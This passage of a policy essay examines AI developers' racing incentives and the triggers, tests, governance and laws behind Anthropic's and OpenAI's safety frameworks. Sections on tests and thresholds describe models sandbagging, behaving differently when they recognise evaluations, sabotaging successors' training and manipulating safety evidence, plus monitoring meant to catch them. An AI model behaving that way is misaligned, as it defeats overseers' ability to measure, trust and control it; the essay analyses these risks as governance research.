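Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum setback risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The difference between the 60% and 90% groups was negligible (d = −0.03). One reason may be that playing Unsafe occasionally carried little risk in both groups. In a nine-round game against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round won the whole prize, with a setback risk of about 7% in the 60% group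 and 10% in the 90% group.

The researchers added the 10% group later. It differed somewhat from the other two (d of about 0.3), but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. A figure caption reports less Unsafe play at the 10% maximum, while the regressions and the discussion indicate more Unsafe play.

The remaining findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. In one regression, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. A different model, preregistered to test attitudes to risk, gave a smaller estimate that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

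The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but this result was no longer statistically significant when the regression left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated odds of an Unsafe choice rose slightly with each step of lead.

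The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that people respond to a rival's risky move with one of their own, which a promise to match relies on. It is less informative about races that risk a shared catastrophe, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players also could not make promises, so it is unknown whether a promise would have slowed the race.

### Do the conditions hold among developers?

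A developer can keep a promise to match other developers' conduct only if it can see what they do. Developers can see one another's released models, but much of what matters happens before release, where others can't see it, such as the start date of Anthropic's postponed training run. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, calls for outside auditors or evaluators. As Gan points out, it does not require their results to be published, and it sets no limit on speed.

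Developers would also need to agree on what counts as racing. Models of the race represent capability as a single number, but real measurements can be inconclusive, as Anthropic's biology tests were. Computing power is easier to measure. A limit on capability research requires someone to distinguish it from safety research, and the same experiment may serve both. A limit on which models a lab may use in its research would require a way to check which ones it uses.

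The models also assume few players. In Gan's scenario, adding a fourth lab is enough to raise the share of computing power that racing labs devote to capability research from 50% to 95%, the most the model allows. Many more than four companies develop advanced AI models. A promise to match "any rival" lets the most reckless company set everyone's pace, but ignoring small rivals gives one of them a chance to catch up. Some developers' competitor clauses, which make a promise depend on what rivals do, face the same problem.

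Shared harm is the condition most likely to hold for the worst dangers, since a loss of control over AI could ruin every developer. Many other harms fall on outsiders, such as the victims of a fraudster who uses a chatbot. If the disaster in the low-risk game hurt only outsiders, two racing firms would get 50 each, the same as they would get by pacing. A's promise to match would then give B no reason to slow down, and the pressure to do so would have to come from the law or customers.

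## The triggers and responses in AI developers' safety policies

Rivals, regulators and customers can rely on a developer's promise only if they know what triggers it and what the developer must then do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover both at length. Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's thresholds come from version 2, dated 15 April 2025, and will probably change. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied one of the framework's thresholds to a new model.

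OpenAI tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic has four thresholds. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that discusses whether it has crossed them.

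| Trigger | How the developer judges it | Response during development and internal use | Response before release | Promise to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | Tests and other evidence | Protection of the weights against theft | Misuse filters, vetting of users exempt from them, constant searches for ways round them | No |
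| Anthropic: AI can stand in for the few specialists able to develop new weapons of this kind | Tests and other evidence | At least the same protection | At least the same safeguards, over more kinds of use | No |
| Anthropic: people rely heavily on AI that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences | Tests of ability and behaviour | Monitoring, with an account of it in the Risk Report | The same account | No |
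| Anthropic: AI automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | Ability to replace researchers, or rate of progress | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, checks on models' behaviour | In-house attacks on the safeguards that outdo outside bug hunters | Only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, High: AI helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | Automated tests, then deeper study if needed | Strong security | Strong safeguards against misuse | Release waits for safeguards |
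| OpenAI, High: AI removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks | The same | Strong security, plus safeguards against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal use | Strong safeguards against misuse | Release and large-scale internal use wait |
| OpenAI, High: AI is worth a capable mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher | The same, against a 2024 baseline | Strong security | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Release waits for safeguards |
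| OpenAI, Critical: any of the three dangers | The same | Safeguards throughout development | Safeguards to a Critical standard | Yes, until OpenAI has specified such a standard |

OpenAI makes the firmer promise to stop, but its restart condition has a gap. Under the framework's table of thresholds, the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, so it could restart after only writing them down. A separate section partly closes this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, the same day that its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described early evidence that its Astra model might already have reached that level.

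Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that a developer at the automated-research threshold be able to make a strong argument that even employees with the most privileged access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow such recommendations on its own. It commits to delaying development in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors, and would "strongly consider" a pause in others. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* contrasts this with the binary trigger in the earlier policy, and quotes a board member who rejected "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

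Other developers have used similar arrangements. METR defines a halting condition as a commitment to stop developing a model if a worrying capability emerges before the right safeguards are ready. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 contained one, under which Meta would hold back a model it rated high-risk and stop developing one it rated critical, unless it could first reduce the danger. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied more on review. A model that reached a "critical capability level" needed a satisfactory safety argument before release. If that level concerned advanced AI-research abilities, the model also needed one before large-scale internal use.

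### Kinds of trigger

Most of the triggers in the table describe something a model can do, and any such trigger needs a point of comparison. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's comparison is with a hypothetical world that has only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, developers can see the total increase in risk across several models. If each of five successive models raises an amateur's chance of making a weapon by two percentage points, each looks almost harmless next to its predecessor, but the fifth puts the chance ten points above the original figure.

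Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies when people rely heavily on a model and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the model has a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and to deceive. Anthropic expects this combination to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A company could therefore cross the threshold by letting an existing model approve changes to the company's code. Tests of the model alone would not reveal this, so someone also has to track its permissions.

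A third kind of trigger is a rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes AI producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. If the pace must last three months, fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate will have occurred before the trigger fires. OpenAI pairs it with a leading indicator, an AI agent that is better than human research scientists.

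Some triggers are much easier to detect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with laws such as the EU's AI Act, relies on legal thresholds of computing power. A developer can count the computing power it uses, but the total is a weak indicator of what the model can do. Developers can also compare a new model with an existing one. Constantin reports that OpenAI requires extra monitoring during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for every model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol.

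A stage of development can also serve as a trigger. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research in sealed-off environments to practical work by employees, and another before release. Developers can tell that a review is due without a capability test, but reviewers still face the difficult task of judging whether the safeguards are good enough for what the model can do and what it will have access to.

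A danger that nobody can measure may get no threshold. OpenAI sets High and Critical levels only for dangers that meet five criteria: the harm must be plausible, severe, newly possible because of AI, either immediate or impossible to undo, and something tests can track closely. OpenAI left nuclear weapons off its main list, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. It also left off a model's ability to undermine its safeguards. OpenAI is still researching both and plans stronger safeguards if it finds a problem, but neither has a level at which development must stop.

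### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

In its broadest form, this threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses models only on AI research, because models are probably strongest there, the field is easier to assess than the others, and faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

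The substitution route applies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, AI that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would count. The models only need to be capable of this, so nobody has to lose a job. Replacing all of the staff is a demanding requirement. If AI did most of a research project almost instantly and left people with tasks that take 5% of the project's original time, projects could finish up to 20 times sooner, but the models still could not replace the staff.

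The acceleration route applies when three conditions are met. First, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improving at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. Third, the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

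The two baselines can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the best earlier rate was 10 points a year on some index of capability. The easy discoveries have since run out, so Anthropic would now expect only 5 points a year without AI, but AI help keeps the rate at 10. AI has doubled the pace that would otherwise be expected, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It revised the definition in July 2026 to settle the question, reasoning that such a steady trend might well continue.

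That reasoning fits a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. It is less convincing for another danger, that people stop understanding the research because AI does so much of it, since this can happen without the research speeding up. The sabotage threshold partly covers this danger, but the company promises to do much less if that threshold is crossed.

#### The words "observe or expect"

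Benchmark results lag behind research, so a company that waits to observe a doubling in the pace of research will find out late. Suppose research starts to move twice as fast in January and a new model takes six months to train and test. The first results to reflect the change arrive in July. If the company wants two more results, three months apart, before it calls this a trend, it will have to wait until the following January. By then, the researchers will have done two years' worth of work at the old pace.

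The word "expect" lets Anthropic act on a forecast before a doubling has been measured, as it did in November 2026. Outsiders can compare a measured doubling with the data, but a forecast is harder to check because it depends on the judgement of the company whose plans it may disrupt. Anthropic must discuss in every Risk Report whether it thinks it has crossed its thresholds, but it can still be too optimistic about when the doubling will happen.

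#### What doubling means

A footnote in the policy explains the arithmetic. In its example of a baseline year, a developer uses three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient. This gives a ninefold "effective scaleup", meaning the old methods would have needed nine times the computing power to achieve the same result. If progress doubles, two such years fit into one. Their gains multiply, so the total is about 81× (9 × 9), not 18×. Monthly growth rises from about 20% to about 44%.

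| What happens in one year | Computing power | Efficiency | Effective scaleup | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Efficiency research moves twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Efficiency research moves three times as fast | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

The table extends the footnote's example to a company whose chip supply keeps growing at the usual rate. To double overall progress, efficiency research must then go three times as fast, because all of the speedup has to come from better methods.

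Doubling researchers' productivity is therefore much easier than reaching the threshold. Even if it doubled the speed of efficiency research, the result would be the one in the middle row, well short of the threshold. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers who think of experiments twice as fast must still share the same chips to run them. Engineers' reports that AI lets them finish twice as much work are thus little evidence of whether Anthropic has reached this threshold. What they describe is closer to OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which compares AI with an assistant for every researcher.

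Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. In April, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant faster progress. The July change was the second revision of the definition in under five months, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". It also suggests adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and call for milder responses.

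OpenAI's fivefold speed-up is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling. If the 2024 pace had been the footnote's 9× a year, five times that pace would be an effective scaleup of about 59,000× in a year (9 to the fifth power). The comparison is rough because the two companies measure different things, but a developer could reach Anthropic's acceleration threshold long before it met OpenAI's lagging indicator.

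### How tests go wrong

A test can miss an ability because the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. For example, a model that solves a task one time in ten will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Anthropic still thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

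OpenAI tries to match what a determined attacker could achieve by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, at its most powerful settings and with the best available supporting software. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone may later find a better way to use the same model. If a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, OpenAI plans either to find a testing method that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

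Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone is evaluating them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the company because one might expect better behaviour under observation. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Such a test can therefore help to rank models, but setting a threshold also requires that a score reflect the same behaviour in the test and in real use.

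As models improve, they get better at spotting artificial details in tests, so a test that worked on one generation may not work on the next. OpenAI therefore also uses evidence from ordinary use and from AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. Both sources can miss problems. In ordinary use, for example, monitors may overlook bad behaviour, and rare failures may take a long time to appear.

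#### Safety margins and false alarms

Karnofsky's buffer compensates for unreliable tests but causes more false alarms. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true ability of 80 points, and test scores follow a bell curve around the true ability with a standard deviation of 5. If the alarm goes off at 80, it misses half the models that have just become dangerous. If it goes off at 70, it misses only about 2% of them, but a harmless model with a true ability of 75 will set it off 84% of the time.

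OpenAI says it wants tests with high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real dangers that set off an alarm. Lowering a test's alarm threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and improving both requires a better test.

False alarms do more harm when the response they trigger is burdensome. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed. A lower threshold would require this monitoring for more models, including some that would have been safe without it. Misuse filters have a similar drawback, since they may block a biologist's legitimate question.

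Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin, measured in the scale of training, between what its tests could detect and the real danger. The 2024 review found that the tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin. The company had no method that could predict the margin with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions, and it dropped the number from the policy. A fixed margin also gives less time as progress speeds up. At the footnote's baseline rate of 9× a year, a model would cross a sixfold margin in about ten months, and at 81× a year in about five.

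Anthropic has also handled uncertainty by responding to a threshold it did not think it had crossed. An older version of its policy had a threshold for AI that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 the company judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to publish a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the previous model, so whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold mattered less. This approach works well when the response is a report, but a company would be less willing to stop training on the same evidence.

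#### A common measure

Since every company runs its own tests, outsiders have trouble comparing the results. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared capability limits for the whole industry. Before a model exceeded a limit, its developer would have to show adequate safeguards. The proposal is not yet company policy. It would define the limits mainly by perplexity, along with other tests.

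Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. It gives a single number that doesn't depend on a choice of exam questions. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so others can't verify them. Skill at predicting text also doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Developers might use perplexity to decide when to examine a model more closely, but it is a poor substitute for that examination.

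### From fixed tests to written arguments

In its first policy, Anthropic specified tests in advance and had its board approve them. In October 2024 it replaced this with a requirement to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks, or might trigger a response well below the level that mattered. It also said that the best tests changed too often for it to be practical to get the board's approval for each one.

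Under one of its original triggers, Anthropic promised in 2023 to adopt stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own to a certain degree. A year later it concluded that this degree did not justify those safeguards, and turned the trigger into a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint would lead to further tests and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer bring them into force automatically. A firmer rule would have forced the company to spend money and effort on the wrong danger. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer changed a trigger because it was mistaken or because it was inconvenient.

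Anthropic later applied the same thinking to the responses. Earlier versions of the policy listed the controls required at each "AI Safety Level". Version 3.4 uses these levels only for safeguards already in place, because Anthropic found that listing controls for future models was too rigid. For future capabilities, the policy describes what a developer should be able to argue. At the sabotage threshold, for example, the developer should argue that its AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At first, showing that the models are not capable of such sabotage may be enough. Later, the developer will probably also have to show that it restricts and monitors the models, and that they have no tendency to deceive.

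OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of those industries, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

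A written argument can be more accurate than a fixed test because it can account for a misleading score. A model may have failed only because the testers gave it poor tools, or passed only because the questions had appeared in its training data. But the freedom to interpret scores also lets a company under pressure explain away a real warning. A score of 83 clearly triggers a policy of stopping at 80 points, whereas a policy that requires a strong argument leaves somebody to decide what counts as strong. Anthropic itself warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

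Anthropic also warns that by the time AI can automate research, it may be doing much of the analysis behind the safety argument, and it may be good at deception. It recommends that developers then consider thoroughly whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. A simple test that people run and score without AI might be less accurate than a long report written with AI, but easier to trust.

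The burden of proof affects what happens when evidence is inconclusive. The 2024 rule required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, so inconclusive evidence led to safeguards. For automated research, version 3.4 treats the threshold as met if Anthropic determines that it is. Taken literally, this leaves the company free to carry on when the evidence is inconclusive.

A policy that relies on judgement can still use fixed tests. OpenAI's framework sets a score in advance for each of its automated tests. If a model exceeds that score, OpenAI's safety advisers must decide whether it has crossed the threshold or whether they need more evidence.

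## Who checks and enforces a developer's own rules

OpenAI employs its own safety advisers, and Anthropic employs the people who judge its models against its thresholds. These employees know the models better than most outsiders do, but many of them also stand to gain when a launch goes ahead. How reliably a developer follows its policy therefore depends on who else sees the decision and whether any of them can stop it.

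### How a decision passes through Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company's own specialists assess the risks of its models and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues look for weak arguments and missing evidence, and outsiders the company trusts usually comment too. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

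The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards, when they receive the report and the internal criticism. Anthropic created the trust to choose a majority of its directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Normally neither body has to approve the report, but both must if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. In that case, Anthropic accepts that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but argues that its own add relatively little to that risk. The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument plays a "major" role, though the Responsible Scaling Officer generally settles questions of interpretation.

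| Who | Powers under the policy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Criticise the draft, report breaches, raise safety concerns in public | Cannot hold up a decision |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve, delay or stop development and release | Need the board and trust when marginal risk plays a major role |
| Board | Veto a report that relies on marginal risk; approve changes to the policy | Otherwise hears of the decision after it is made |
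| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Veto a report that relies on marginal risk; demand an outside review; reject a proposed reviewer | The same |
| Outside reviewer | Publish criticism | Cannot delay or veto |
| Annual compliance reviewer | Find that the company skipped a step | Does not judge whether the outcome was safe |

Of those listed, only the board can punish anyone. It can dismiss a chief executive who ignores the policy, a power not shown in the table.

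Anthropic staff can report a suspected breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work under that officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic must investigate these reports and update the board on them every quarter. When it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but telling the public is optional. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, so many people could notice if it were misleading. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, notes that the channel covers only breaches of this policy. Separate policies, which were unpublished when AIWI wrote, cover other misconduct.

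Anthropic disclosed some small breaches in its review of the first year under its policy. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and staff replaced some placeholder tests although the policy arguably required an amendment first. Anthropic judged that both posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing them. The longer interval may well have led to better tests, but Anthropic itself judged the breach harmless and relaxed the rule it had broken.

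The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust, and a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. A waiting period, like those many constitutions require for amendments, would make it harder to change a threshold just as a model approaches it.

### When outsiders must be let in

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold, and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can find that the public version omits too much. Anthropic itself decides whether a model crosses the threshold, so if it wrongly concludes that a model does not, it is not required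 to get the review that might have exposed the mistake.

Since April 2026, the trust has been able to avoid this problem by requesting a review itself. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Even after Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, a review was not clearly compulsory. The review rule applies to models that cross the threshold, whereas the declaration was about the company's expected rate of progress. Zinner notes that one day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. Anthropic could therefore argue that it did not yet have a model to which the rule applied.

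Reviewers must have experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead. They should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic chooses the reviewers in consultation with the board, but the trust must approve them.

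The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, so the comments may appear more than five weeks after the chief executive has approved the report. Anthropic wants to move the review ahead of the board's, but has not promised to. It also does not have to change its plans if the reviewers disagree. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, but the reviewers could only publish that finding.

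Anthropic can redact the public report for legal reasons, or to protect trade secrets, public safety or someone's privacy, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. Reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and they comment on whether the public redactions are reasonable.

The reviewers' publications raise the same difficulty. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" from METR's work on the speed of its research and that this made the work harder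 to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. If he is right, the public has to rely on reviewers for the most important evidence.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could examine more than the report. Under Amodei's September plan, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check that the company follows its stated practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the idea, but thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither is giving the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual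 property.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it assured the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could halt a release, so that power no longer rests only on OpenAI's own policy.

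OpenAI has also automated part of the enforcement. Once a manager decides to stop a research job, a central system called Control Room can end the model's output within 35 seconds, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). If Control Room fails, research jobs on frontier models also stop producing output. This comes closer to a binding pre-commitment than any written rule, but a manager still has to give the order.

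Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, governance bodies inside Google judge whether a model's safety argument is adequate. They can withhold approval if it is not, but they belong to the company that wants to release the model.

In all three companies, people who answer for commercial success play a large part in judging whether the trigger has been met. Anthropic's chief executive has an interest in finding that it has not, since finding that it has could bring delays or compulsory review. Anthropic still declared its threshold met in November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public. But it did so in a filing with the securities regulator, and American law lets investors sue over materially misleading statements in a prospectus. Securities law does not oblige Anthropic to keep its safety promises, but it makes misleading investors about them expensive.

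### What the law adds

Statutes can add a penalty that the developer does not control. They differ in whether they require a developer to have a policy, to follow it, or to meet a standard set by someone else.

| | Have a policy? | Follow it? | Meet an outside standard? | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
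| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, for developers that sign the code of practice | Yes, under the code | Yes, a general duty to assess and reduce serious risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
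| White House accord | Internal controls | By promise only | No | None | September 2026 |

Only California's attorney general can seek the civil penalty under SB 53. The law also protects safety staff from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel, so it partly backs up Anthropic's internal checks. New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report safety incidents. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Illinois' SB 315, which Anthropic also supported, as another transparency measure.

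These laws do not require a developer to submit its best-known policy. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, so breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically break California law. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that this framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on the internal use of models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Whoever is right, a company that can choose which document the law applies to has a reason to put its more demanding promises in the other one.

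The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate serious risks regardless of their own policies. A developer that signs the accompanying code of practice writes a safety framework, decides which levels of risk are acceptable, and submits the framework and reports on its models to the EU's AI Office. The code also calls for independent evaluation, with some exceptions. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show another way that it complies with the Act. The developer still sets much of the standard, but a regulator can find it inadequate, and the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

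The fines also differ greatly in size. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of sales, while a fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion. Only the EU's penalty rises with revenue, which matters because companies are more tempted to break a promise when they stand to gain more by breaking it.

The White House accord has no penalty, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the six companies agreed to an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. The accord may still give directors and staff something to cite in an argument with management.

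### Scoring promises, and the case for internal audit

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well companies keep promises of this kind. They turned eight commitments that companies first made in 2023 into specific criteria and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

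The scores measure what outsiders can verify, which was very little for security. A company that scored zero may have guarded its weights well and said nothing about it, which is sometimes a sensible way to protect them.

A second study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), assessed the quality of the promises themselves. It scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, so a company could follow its framework fully and still manage its risks badly.

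An internal auditor could check what the public cannot see. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, argues for a permanent team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The team would test whether the company's controls work, and staff could bring concerns to it. At Anthropic, it could examine whether tests ran on time and whether the chief executive saw the strongest internal objections, then report to the directors without going through him. Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow work down, may come under management's influence, and need enough expertise to spot bad practice. An annual outside review would be less exposed to management's influence, but an internal team could report a problem in the week it happens.

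### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Amodei wants the law to do what company policies cannot. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei names five principles for legislation, and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, sets out what they would involve:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
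3. Independent evaluators would have access to companies similar to that of employees.
4. A much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could contribute to research on improving later models.
5. Developers could not train or release models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The wait would slow a loop in which each new model helps to build the next. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait 26. According to InfoQ, Amodei thinks 14 days is still enough to prevent the tightest loop, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. But the rule would not stop older models from contributing to the research, and somebody would have to decide which new models are capable enough for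 the rule to apply.

The power to block a model would be the largest change, because it would move the final decision outside the company. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in September, was less ambitious. The head of its federal affairs team, quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, said the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to block a model, with support from an independent evaluator's assessment. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Amodei now wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and says that complying with it should not shield companies from liability.

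Critics disagree about whether the plan goes too far or not far enough. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, objects that the sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress covers any model trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. He argues that start-ups adapting an existing model would bear the same burden as the largest laboratories. But The Decoder reports that the framework Anthropic published in June applied only to developers that also had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A bill that kept those conditions would spare almost every start-up. Representative Greg Casar thinks the plan does too little. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

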